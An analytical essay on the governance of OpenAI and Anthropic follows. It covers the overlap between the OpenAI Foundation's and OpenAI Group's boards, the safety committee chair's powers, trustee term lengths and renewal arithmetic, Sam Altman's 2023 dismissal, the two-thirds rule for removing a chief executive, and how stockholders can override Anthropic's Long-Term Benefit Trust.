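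According to the OpenAI Foundation's list of announcements, Christiano joined its board on 9 September 2026, before Delaware's one-year deadline of 28 October. He and Kolter gave the Foundation two directors without seats on the company's board, which met Delaware's condition.

It is less clear whether OpenAI met California's requirement. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. If "current" means a director in office then, Desmond-Hellmann or one of the others would have had to leave OpenAI Group's board, and the Foundation's announcements up to early October mention no such departure. If it means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, Christiano's appointment is enough.

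The first reading seems more natural, because the word "current" would add nothing under the second. It also fits OpenAI's promise that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests someone leaving a seat at the company. In its announcement, however, the Foundation presents Christiano's appointment as building on its commitments to both attorneys general. A director may also have moved without an announcement, or California may have accepted the substitute.

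The two readings lead to different boards, because moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people serving on both, while adding a new one would not. The Foundation added Christiano, who did not sit on the company's board. It also added Vélez and Vince to both boards, which raised the number of shared directors from seven after Summers's departure to nine.

### The chair of the Safety and Security Committee

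The Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require changes or stop a release, even when the model's measured risk falls within OpenAI's limits. Kolter has chaired the committee since before the restructuring, and he was the only Foundation director without a vote on OpenAI Group's board until Christiano joined.

Both attorneys general insisted that the committee belong to the Foundation and that its chair not sit on the company's board. They also gave the chair the right to attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and to receive the directors' regular information and anything else they get on safety and security. OpenAI Group had to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety.

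When OpenAI Group's directors discuss releasing a model, Kolter can listen and read the same papers they do. He cannot vote at the meeting, but he can take the question to his committee, which can block the release. Because he is not a director of the company, he has no duty to balance its stockholders' interests against the mission. OpenAI Group's directors must also disregard those interests on safety questions, but they have to weigh them when they decide questions about revenue.

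Kolter cannot assume that the committee will follow him, because its members include D'Angelo and Nakasone, who sit on both boards. The memorandum named him chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee that he will stay. The Foundation's board presumably chooses the chair, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company whose releases he can block. His replacement would have to be someone who serves only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano is currently the only other director who does. California is entitled to advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but appointing a new chair would not by itself change that authority.

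### Whether the Foundation could replace a captured company board

Suppose Kolter and Christiano conclude that investors or management have captured OpenAI Group's board, and they propose a new one. If the Foundation's directors decide by simple majority, the proposal needs six votes, and the other four must come from directors who also sit on the board being replaced. Some of them might agree, for instance if they had been outvoted at the company. But if the company's whole board has been captured, so has a majority of the Foundation's board, which is supposed to choose the new directors.

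The Foundation's approval rights have the same defect. If OpenAI Group's directors vote unanimously to create a new class of voting shares, the proposal goes to the Foundation, where the same nine people have nine of the eleven votes. The second vote could still come out differently, because as Foundation directors they owe their duty to the mission, while on commercial matters their duty at the company includes stockholders' interests. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in this distinction, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Training may help honest directors who confuse the two roles, but it is unlikely to make people reverse a decision they have just made and believe is right.

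OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. A separate Foundation board that met a few times a year might know too little to tell when the company was going wrong, or might replace good directors because of a misunderstanding. Two boards with different members could also give the company conflicting instructions. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, adds a financial reason to treat the two organisations' interests as aligned, which is that the Foundation's shares gain value as the company succeeds and the money pays for its charitable work.

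The argument about information is weaker than it looks, because Kolter gets the company's board papers and attends its board meetings without a seat on the board. The Foundation could give other directors the same observer status. The argument about conflict between the boards remains, but a supervisory body is meant to create some conflict. Taylor's financial argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because a Foundation that depends on the share price for its charitable budget has its own reason to go along with a profitable but dangerous decision.

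Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen goes further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" that it ever imposed its values on the business. One counterexample is the nonprofit board's dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023, but most of the directors who dismissed him lost their seats within days, so the episode is poor evidence that the control works. The Safety and Security Committee can also block a release without replacing anyone. Weissman's complaint applies better to the power to appoint directors, which is a weak check while the Foundation keeps appointing its own members.

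The two separate directors can still ask questions that colleagues with company seats might avoid, alert the attorneys general if they think the others have abandoned the mission, and examine transactions in which the other nine have a conflict of interest. But they would need a majority to replace the company's board against its members' wishes. For that, four of the nine shared directors would have to give up their seats at OpenAI Group, or the Foundation would have to add eight more directors without company seats, and neither state required anything close to that.

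## How long trustees and directors serve

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, according to the company's 2023 announcement, which sets no limit on the number of terms. OpenAI's public description of its structure gives no term length or term limit for the directors of the Foundation or of OpenAI Group.

The length of a term determines only how often someone must decide whether a member stays. How long members serve depends mostly on how often they are reappointed or re-elected.

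### What the companies have published

Anthropic's announcement and the explanation by Morley and colleagues, both written in 2023, describe a one-year term for the five voting trustees. The Trust also has an Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law. If all five voting terms ended on the same day without a renewal, the Trust would presumably still exist, but it would have nobody to elect directors.

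Anthropic may have changed the trustees' term since 2023, as it changed several other governance rules before its listing. The registration statement it filed in October 2026 opens with a summary of the Trust that covers the trustees' independence, expertise and power over directors but doesn't include the length of their term.

There is weak evidence that one-year terms were still in use in 2026. When Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left the Trust, Anthropic announced in January that they had "concluded their terms", which suggests fixed appointments, though people also use that phrase as a polite way to describe a resignation. In October, loops still treated the 2023 sentence as the current rule, but it was relying on the same 2023 announcement. If the rule has applied throughout, Neil Buddy Shah, a trustee since 2023, has already had about three renewals.

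As loops points out, the unpublished trust agreement may contain further rules on choosing trustees. It could limit terms, or settle what happens when a term ends and the trustees can't agree. Suppose a trustee's one-year term ends and her four colleagues split two against two. She would leave if the agreement requires a majority to renew her, but would stay, possibly for years, if it keeps her in office until a majority picks a successor. Under Delaware law, company directors normally stay in office until their successors take over, but a trust agreement can set its own rule.

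Anthropic's seven directors probably also serve one-year terms for now. A Delaware company elects its whole board every year unless it divides the board into groups. The Standard reports that Anthropic will do so, with three-year terms, only once the founders' special share is gone. The charter could still set a different term for the four Class T directors.

OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware detail who appoints directors but not how long they serve. This matters little at OpenAI Group, because the Foundation can replace any director at any time.

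Terms matter more at the Foundation, whose directors choose one another. Suppose decisions take six votes, and the other ten directors split evenly over whether to keep a colleague, who abstains. He leaves if his term has just expired and he needs a majority to continue, but he stays if he has no fixed term and his critics need a majority to remove him. Delaware's default for nonprofit corporations favours him, since a director serves until he resigns, is removed or is replaced. If the Foundation's bylaws simply followed that default, its board would never have to vote on whether a sitting director should continue.

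### From terms to expected service

Let T be the length of a term in years and r the probability that a member gets another term when one ends. Everyone serves a first term. A fraction r of members goes on to a second, r² to a third, and so on. The average number of terms is therefore 1 + r + r² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − r), and the expected length of service is

T / (1 − r)

A limit of k terms cuts the sum off after k entries, which gives

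T(1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

Both formulas assume that r is the same for every member and at every renewal, and that nobody leaves mid-term. The renewal rates below are illustrations, not estimates for any of these bodies.

| Term | Chance of renewal | Limit | Expected service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | None | 10 years |
| 1 year | 90% | Six terms | 4.7 years |
| 1 year | 95% | None | 20 years |
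| 1 year | 95% | Six terms | 5.3 years |
| 3 years | 50% | None | 6 years |

A body with one-year terms can keep its members longer than a body with three-year terms. A body with one-year terms and no limit on renewals would have to turn down about one renewal in six to bring expected service down to six years.

The table also shows why a limit matters. Without one, raising the chance of renewal from 90% to 95% doubles expected service. With a limit of six terms, the same change adds only about seven months. Outsiders usually can't observe the chance of renewal, and colleagues who get on well can push it close to 100%. With a published limit, outsiders know the longest anyone can serve, whatever the chance of renewal.

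A limit of six one-year terms would end many people's service early. Without it, 53% of members would go on to a seventh term, assuming a 90% chance of renewal each time. The main drawback of a limit is that it would remove some members who are very good at the job.

The assumption that r is constant is doubtful. Colleagues may find it harder to drop someone after ten years than after one, or a long-serving member may get tired and stop standing. Members also differ from each other. If half of them have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half 50%, the first group serves 20 years on average and the second group two, so the overall average is 11 years. Putting the average chance of renewal, 72.5%, into the formula would give only 3.6 years.

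So a body can lose many members while a few others stay for decades. Those few would help choose many of the newcomers and would know the organisation's history better than anyone they chose. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of whether a self-perpetuating body has become entrenched.

### Whether one year is too short

One practical objection to Anthropic's term for trustees is that they have other jobs and elect their own successors, so frequent vacancies could force them to spend much of their time on the Trust searching for candidates. If several terms ended together, the Trust could also lose most of its institutional memory at once, a risk that staggered terms would reduce.

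The usual defense of one-year terms is that they are normal for board seats and that people often serve much longer because they can stand again. The trustees then largely decide how often they have to search for replacements.

The arithmetic mostly supports the reply. If each of the five trustees has a 90% chance of renewal each year, the Trust needs one new trustee every two years on average and none in 59% of years. The chance of losing three or more in one year is below 1%. If the chance of renewal were 50%, the objection would be serious, because the Trust would need two or three new trustees a year on average and would lose at least three in half of all years.

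These figures are based on the assumption that departures are independent, but trustees might leave for a shared reason. Three could resign after disagreeing with the company over the same release, or leave for jobs in the same new administration. Staggering would not help much, because it spreads out when terms end but doesn't stop anyone from resigning early.

The reply addresses the worry about constant searching by expecting trustees to renew each other nearly every time, which raises a deeper problem. Morley and colleagues gave frequent re-evaluation as the reason for one-year terms, but an evaluation that almost everyone passes may not be rigorous. It could still be useful if trustees work harder because they know it is coming, or if those who expect to fail step down first. Outsiders cannot tell whether trustees renew each other because they all meet demanding standards or out of politeness.

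Staggering would also achieve less with one-year terms than with longer ones. Even if the five terms ended on different dates, all five would end within twelve months. Five-year terms with one ending each year would limit scheduled departures to one a year, but each trustee would go five years without a review.

Staggering the trustees' terms would have a modest advantage even if each term lasted only one year. When all the terms end on the same day, trustees vote on each other at about the same time and can easily trade support. The other four trustees have less immediate reason to worry about their own seats if only one term is ending.

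### Review by colleagues

Morley and colleagues describe the one-year term as a form of accountability that balances the trustees' independence, and don't claim that it makes them more independent. But the trustees' independence does depend partly on who reviews them, and here the reviewers are the other trustees.

There is a good case for letting the trustees decide whether to renew each other's terms. They know which colleagues read the papers, attend meetings and ask useful questions, and they can decline to renew a weak trustee without proving misconduct. More importantly, neither the chief executive nor the investors have a vote. If Anthropic's management renewed the trustees each year, a trustee who planned to replace a director against management's wishes would risk losing her seat. Under the published rule, she keeps it as long as her colleagues support her.

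A trustee's seat is much less safe if the other trustees disagree with her. Suppose four trustees think the company is handling its risks well and the fifth wants to replace a Class T director. To remove the fifth trustee, the others only have to wait for her term to end, which takes at most a year and on average six months. They may have decent reasons, such as thinking that she is wrong, or that the meetings have become unpleasant and someone else would get more done.

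They don't need to plan it, either. If a trustee's disagreement lowers her chance of renewal from 90% to 70% each year, her expected service from the start of a term falls from 10 years to 3.3. A trustee who understands this might save her objections for the one or two questions she cares about most, or keep quiet altogether. Then no one would be dismissed, and the Trust would look stable and harmonious to outsiders.

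Management may also have some influence over renewals. If its right to be consulted about appointments covers renewals, the chief executive can give his opinion on all five trustees every year. That could matter when a majority of the trustees are already irritated with another trustee.

A longer term would better protect a trustee whose colleagues want to get rid of her. A single six-year term and a limit of six one-year terms both cap her service at six years. The one-year terms give her colleagues five votes at which they can refuse to renew her, while the single term gives them none. But if she stops paying attention in her second year, the single term would keep her on the Trust for four more years, unless somebody has a separate power to remove her. A three-year term, renewable once, would be a compromise, with one vote after three years.

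Review by colleagues makes the Trust more independent of outsiders but each trustee more dependent on the majority. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if the most likely failure is a trustee who loses interest. It looks worse if the most likely failure is a gradual drift towards management's view, because three trustees who had drifted could, if a simple majority decides, decline to renew the other two within a year.

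For a body meant to act mainly in extreme events, losing dissenters seems more serious than keeping an inattentive trustee. An inattentive trustee deprives the Trust of one vote of five, while the loss of its dissenters could mean that nobody warns of a problem when it matters. A limit on terms caps how long a trustee can stay but doesn't protect her before then, so she would need a longer term as well.

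### Annual elections under a founder's majority

Companies with ordinary shareholder voting also use one-year terms, and the result again depends on who votes. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, and Meta each put their whole board up for election every year. Supporters of annual elections like them because shareholders who dislike the chief executive's pay or strategy wait at most a year to vote against the directors who approved it.

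This works only if those shareholders can win. Suppose a founder holds a fraction f of the votes and supports the sitting directors. If everyone votes, the other shareholders need more than 0.5/(1 − f) of their own votes to outvote the founder. They need about 71% when the founder has 30%, and about 91% when the founder has 45%, which is nearly impossible to get from thousands of separate investors. If the founder holds more than half, the others lose even if they all vote together.

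Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, in both cases through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg can therefore decide whether a Meta director is re-elected. If he is content with the board, the only directors who leave are those who choose to. The annual election also gives him a convenient occasion to drop a director he is annoyed with, so the short term makes directors more responsive to him.

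Meta's experience suggests that the other shareholders can do little at an annual meeting. According to The Straits Times, the company spent years resisting activist shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. The activists were trying to change policy, not to unseat directors, but they faced the same majority. A board answerable to all shareholders might not have acted sooner, since many investors may have been happy with the profits.

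SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also belongs in this group. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. The length of a director's term therefore makes little difference, because she needs his support to be re-elected whether she faces a vote every year or every three years.

A founder's voting majority can shrink when the founder sells shares or the company issues new ones. Meta has proposed changing its share structure to preserve Zuckerberg's control, and The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that opponents challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery in the autumn. The Class F share held by Anthropic's founders keeps its 50.1% of the general votes however many shares the company issues, and it has no expiry date.

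If elections for the three seats this share controls are annual, they will put little pressure on Dario or Daniela Amodei as long as most of the founders support them. A Class T director instead has to satisfy the trustees, who may face a vote of their own before the director's next election.

Investors could decide the three seats if the founders cannot agree, because the Class F share then votes in the same proportions as everyone else's shares, according to The Legal 500. Each continuing founder has one vote, so a tie is unlikely while all seven vote, but once one leaves, the other six could split three to three. Even then, the founders might have considerable influence as ordinary shareholders, since their holdings, as Financial Express lists them from the prospectus, total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options.

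## How directors and chief executives are removed

A director can lose her seat before her term ends if someone has the power to remove her. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held that power over one another from the start. They used it in November 2023, when they also dismissed the chief executive. Most of the directors responsible lost their own seats within a week.

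### OpenAI's first bylaws

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry, contains the full text of the nonprofit's bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016. The bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members. Only members could elect and remove directors, set the size of the board (between one and seven) and amend the bylaws. Members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause.

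The Foundation's bylaws required directors to stand for election every year, though each stayed in office until a successor took over. The Foundation must have changed these bylaws since, because it now has eleven directors. It is unclear whether the Foundation kept the annual elections.

The directors could act in two capacities, under different rules:

- As members, they needed no meeting and no prior notice if a majority of them signed a written consent.
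- As the board, they needed 48 hours' notice of a meeting (four days by post), or the signature of every director if they acted without one.

Suppose a board of six includes the chief executive and one ally, and the other four want to dismiss him. They have enough votes at a board meeting, but the notice would give him two days to rally support. If they skip the meeting, they need all six signatures, including his own. The bylaws let them avoid both problems in two steps:

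1. Acting as members, the four sign a consent that removes the chief executive and his ally from the board. Four of six is a majority.
2. Acting as the board, which now has only four directors, they sign a second consent that dismisses him as chief executive. Four of four is unanimous.

They could do all this in an afternoon without warning anyone. With proper notice, as few as three votes could dismiss him, because four directors made a quorum and a decision needed only a majority of those present.

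On smaller boards, even fewer votes were needed to remove a director. The 2017 form lists three directors: Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Christopher Clark. Any two of them could have removed the third.

A director who lost his seat in the first step might have had grounds to challenge it in court. Under the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, it "shall not have any members", and under Delaware law a certificate normally prevails over conflicting bylaws.

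### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six seats, Fortune (2023) reported. Three belonged to executives: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur).

In June 2023, Altman presented the board's power to fire him as a safeguard. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes him as saying, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

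At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas. Sutskever and the three outside directors were on it, but Brockman was not. According to Znews' *Cuộc họp 15 phút sa thải Sam Altman*, a Vietnamese account, Sutskever told him that the board had dismissed him and would soon announce it. The directors asked him to support Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and he agreed. When he tried to log back in to his computer, it was locked.

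Sutskever messaged Brockman at 12:19 and, on a second call a few minutes later, told him that he had lost his board seat but could stay as president. Brockman resigned that day.

The sequence fits the two-step method, but it is unclear whether the 2016 bylaws still applied or which procedure the four directors followed. In any case, they had the four votes they needed.

The public statement said Altman was removed because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but it gave no examples. The news also surprised the investors, one of whom told Fortune that they had received no warning.

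Over the weekend the company tried to reassure its staff by telling them that the dismissal resulted from a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices (Fortune, 2023). This may have calmed some people, but it also ruled out most of the reasons that could have persuaded employees to accept the decision. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

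By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. Fortune (2023) reports that more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed the letter threatening to quit, a slightly higher count than Fan and Nguyen's. OpenAI's new leadership could therefore expect to lose more than 90% of its employees to Microsoft, which was ready to hire them.

Two of the signatures were especially damaging. Murati signed first, even though she had brought concerns about Altman's management to the board before his dismissal, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired.

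Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed as one of the three directors who would rebuild it. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, so after the agreement D'Angelo was the only one of the previous Friday morning's six directors still on the board.

### What the directors said afterwards

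An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker recounts. More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company went to trial in Oakland. Several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 7 May the jury watched recorded testimony from a former director who had voted to remove Altman and who said his pattern of deception had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*.

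The directors also worried about how little they knew of Altman's personal investments and the conflicts of interest these might create, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*.

These accounts fit the board's original statement fairly well, and better than they fit a theory popular at the time, that the directors feared Altman was releasing AI products too quickly. Sutskever may have had that fear, as The New York Times reported, but it does not seem to have been the directors' shared reason. The former directors have an interest in defending their decision, and they gave this evidence in a case brought by a competitor of OpenAI.

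Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) reported. Such an order would have removed the chief executive without a board vote. The jury rejected Musk's case in May. The case was about the company's conversion, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to remove Altman in 2023.

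### Why the legal power failed

The board fired its chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, put it more loosely when he told Guest and Meaker that "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad".

The directors' legal position was strong even on the Monday. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and after Sutskever changed his mind the other three still had a majority. Under the 2016 bylaws, those three could have removed Sutskever too, chosen new directors and carried on, and the investors had no vote to stop them.

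But the employees could leave, and Microsoft could hire them. Employees also owned part of the holding company beneath the nonprofit, alongside Microsoft and several venture capital firms, so many of them stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. The directors could keep legal control of an organisation with few staff and no obvious source of funding, or give up their seats. If they believed that OpenAI's mission required it to stay at the frontier of AI, keeping their seats would not have served that mission.

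Accounts differ on how much of this was the directors' fault. Witnesses at the trial said the directors had followed bad legal advice, while outside experts were more inclined to blame poor governance, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, was more forgiving. She told Hood and Hudson during the crisis that abrupt leadership changes almost always bring turmoil, and that this shouldn't stop boards from making big changes they think necessary.

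The directors made avoidable mistakes. They gave the staff no examples of the dishonesty they alleged, and the successor they had chosen was campaigning for Altman's return within three days. With better preparation, they might have kept more of the staff. It is less likely that they could have kept enough, because even after a well-explained dismissal, employees would still have had a popular former leader, a large financial stake and a job offer from Microsoft.

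The episode also changed the incentives for later directors. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats within five days, and he returned to the board within four months. A director who now doubts him knows that even if she wins a vote to dismiss him, she could lose her seat and he could keep his job.

### The two-thirds rule

Stokel-Walker explains that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a new model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a particular release, but if the chief executive's judgment is poor in general, someone has to be able to replace him.

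Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive became harder in October 2025. Under the new bylaws, two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors must agree, whereas previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. This account comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, summarises his analysis.

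Delaware law permits this. DarrowEverett's *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman’s Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster* explains that, by default, the board appoints and removes officers or the bylaws set another method.

OpenAI Group has nine directors, and only Altman is an employee. Two-thirds of the other eight is 5.33, so a dismissal needs six votes. The table shows how the number of votes needed has changed with the size of the board, assuming the rule counts every non-employee director in office, not just those at the meeting.

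| Period | Non-employee directors | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Votes that block a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the restructuring, October 2025 | 7 (probably) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| After Larry Summers left, November 2025 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Since July 2026 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

With six non-employee directors, the two-thirds rule required four votes, the same as a simple majority. The requirement rose to six votes when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July 2026. If both support Altman, he needs only one more director to block his removal.

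The move from one board to the other also changes who can vote. If the Foundation's board still made the decision by simple majority, six of its eleven members could dismiss Altman, and Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would each have a vote. Neither has one under the new rule, because they sit only on the Foundation's board.

If the two-thirds requirement applies to all non-employee directors in office, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against dismissal. Mint reported in April 2026 that some shareholders had privately suggested Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, as Altman's successor. If Taylor abstained because he stood to get the job, six of the other seven non-employee directors would have to vote for dismissal under that reading.

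### Rash votes and protected executives

The new rule probably wouldn't have prevented Altman's dismissal in November 2023, though preventing a repeat is the obvious argument for it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all employees, so the rule would have counted only the votes of D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. A two-thirds majority would have required two of those votes, and all three voted to dismiss him.

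On the present board, though, the rule makes a real difference. Suppose each of the eight non-employee directors has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the chief executive should go, and they decide independently. The results are:

| | Five votes needed | Six votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dismissing a chief executive who should go | 81% | 55% |
| Chance of dismissing one who should stay | 6% | 1% |

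The extra vote prevents most wrongful dismissals, but these were already rare. With it, a chief executive who should be removed keeps the job 45% of the time, up from 19%. The extra vote seems worthwhile only if wrongly dismissing a chief executive does several times as much damage as wrongly keeping one, or if good chief executives face removal votes much more often than bad ones.

A supporter of the rule could reasonably say that a wrongful dismissal does that much damage, since hundreds of people may leave for rival companies. A decision with six votes behind it is also more likely to last than one that a single director can undo by changing his mind.

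However, the assumption that directors judge independently makes the rule look better than it is. Directors get much of their information from the same source, management, and the former directors complained in 2023 that this information was unreliable. If a chief executive misleads the board, several directors will probably be wrong in the same direction. A high threshold then most protects an executive who is good at misleading people, because he needs to convince only three of the eight directors.

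Other rules can prevent hasty decisions without protecting a chief executive this much. For example, the bylaws could require a simple majority at two meetings a week apart, with a hearing in between. This would have given OpenAI's directors time to collect evidence and warn the largest investors. It would also give the chief executive a week to organise a staff revolt, but the extra time may make little difference, since Altman's supporters needed only a weekend in 2023.

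### Whether the Foundation can get round the threshold

While OpenAI was revising its plans in 2025, Not For Private Gain cited reports that nobody had yet decided whether the nonprofit's board would be able to dismiss the new company's directors or executives. OpenAI's later memorandum with the California Attorney General allows the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to remove directors, but has no clause on dismissing the chief executive.

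The Foundation can still influence that decision by changing who votes on it. Suppose five of OpenAI Group's eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman and three object. The vote fails because it needs six. But all eight also sit on the Foundation's board, and if Kolter and Christiano join the five, they have seven of that board's eleven votes. If the Foundation requires only a simple majority, they can remove one of the three objectors from the company's board. Five votes are then enough to dismiss Altman, because only seven non-employee directors remain.

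A two-thirds vote requires at least two supporters for every objector. If the eight split four against four, the Foundation would have to remove two objectors, leaving four supporters and two objectors. The four supporters would have exactly the six Foundation votes they need if Kolter and Christiano both joined them. With only three supporters, the plan would fail because even with Kolter and Christiano they would have five of the eleven votes.

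The Foundation can therefore use its power to reduce the number of company directors who must agree from six to four. Adding directors instead would be harder, because from a four-four split the Foundation would have to find and appoint four people who supported the dismissal.

All this depends on the Foundation's voting rule, which is unpublished. If removing a company director also required two-thirds of the Foundation's board, that would mean eight of eleven votes. Six of the company's non-employee directors would still have to agree, so going through the Foundation would offer no advantage.

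The Foundation would keep this power even if it sold its stake in the company, Bracy writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026).

Still, directors would find this difficult in practice. They would have to remove colleagues for disagreeing with them, in full view of the staff, and then keep serving with them on the Foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general might be entitled to advance notice. Altman would stay on both boards after his dismissal until the Foundation removed him. He would presumably then count as a non-employee director, so he could vote on whether to dismiss his successor.

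### Removing Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", according to the company's registration statement. One exception is the fourth seat, where a removal needs the consent of the board's nominating committee.

The statement's summary mentions no grounds for removal. Under Delaware's default rules, stockholders can remove directors of an undivided board without cause, but if a separate class of shares elects a director, only that class can do so. The founders therefore cannot use their 50.1% of the general votes to remove Reed Hastings without cause. The default rules may let all stockholders vote together on removal for cause, and the founders would then have a majority unless the charter reserves the decision for the Trust.

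The board is planned to become staggered after the founders' special share is gone, which could weaken the Trust's power. Under Delaware's default rule, voters can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause. Unless the charter preserves the Trust's right to remove directors without cause, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who has simply stopped supporting the mission.

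### Whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic

Two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, an Anthropic spokesperson explained how Anthropic's structure differed. "The LTBT [Long-Term Benefit Trust] could not remove the CEO or President", the spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, adding that this would remain true after the Trust had chosen a majority of the directors.

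Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, so it resembles OpenAI's old board more closely than the Trust does. If all four Class T seats are filled, those directors hold four of the seven votes and, if they agree, can dismiss Dario Amodei without asking the trustees. In 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman.

Some features of Anthropic's structure make a sudden dismissal less likely. OpenAI's directors answered to nobody outside their own board and had no duty to protect investors' money. Anthropic's directors have to balance stockholders' interests against the mission, and they know the trustees can replace them if they act foolishly. If the trustees want a new chief executive and the directors resist, the trustees have to replace directors first, which would give Amodei plenty of warning.

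An empty Class T seat makes it even harder to dismiss the chief executive, because he can break a three-three tie, including one over his own dismissal unless a conflict-of-interest rule prevents him. Abstaining might also save him, because Delaware's usual rule requires a majority of the directors present, and three votes out of six is not a majority. If he left the room, three of the remaining five would be enough.

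Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI on policy and spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought Anthropic's founders wanted stability above all. Asked whether a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic, she told TheWrap, "Yes, I think we could." Her answer still seems right, because Anthropic's rules mainly address the kind of sudden dismissal of a chief executive that four people carried out at OpenAI. They do much less about the pressure from staff and a large investor that then made the decision impossible to sustain.

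Anthropic may be more vulnerable to that second half than OpenAI was. The founders choose three of the directors, so the board could dismiss Amodei as chief executive but could not remove him as a director. His sister chairs the board, and the other founders might leave with him. Now that the company is listed, the directors would also see the cost of their decision in a lower share price as soon as trading began.

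The directors who dismissed him would be more secure than OpenAI's were, because their seats would depend on the trustees, who own no shares and have no jobs at the company to lose. If the trustees refused to replace them, a letter from the staff could not force the directors out, though they might still choose to resign. The employees could also leave, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do.

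## Who can override or end Anthropic's trust

The trustees can protect a director from angry staff or investors only while the trustees keep their own seats and the Class T share. Before the listing, Anthropic's stockholders could change or end the Trust against the trustees' wishes if enough stockholders voted together. The listing gave the seven co-founders a majority of the general votes and created a new class of shares for employees, so the power to override the Trust has probably moved towards the people who run the company.

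### The stockholders' override before the listing

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes the override as a compromise. The company wanted a Trust that was hard to get around when the stakes were high, but it also kept a way to correct design mistakes even if the trustees objected.

Morley and colleagues list three ways to make changes that materially affect the Trust or its rights:

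- the trustees and the stockholders agree
- the trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board
- a supermajority of the stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees

The directors no longer had a role in this process once the Trust could elect most of them, presumably because the trustees would otherwise have been seeking consent from people they had chosen. The same procedures applied to the trust agreement, the company's charter and the main contracts between the company and the Trust.

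Neither of these 2023 accounts gives the size of the supermajority. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the site AI Lab Watch, got Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware and quoted the clause that sets it in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. The figures people usually cite, 75% of the votes and later 85%, are correct, but stockholders could also act without reaching them if enough holders in each of three groups agreed.

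| | At first | From one year after the final phase-in date |
|---|---|---|
| **One vote of all voting stock** | 75% | 85% |
| **Or three separate votes:** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock (2021 investors) | Majority | 50% |
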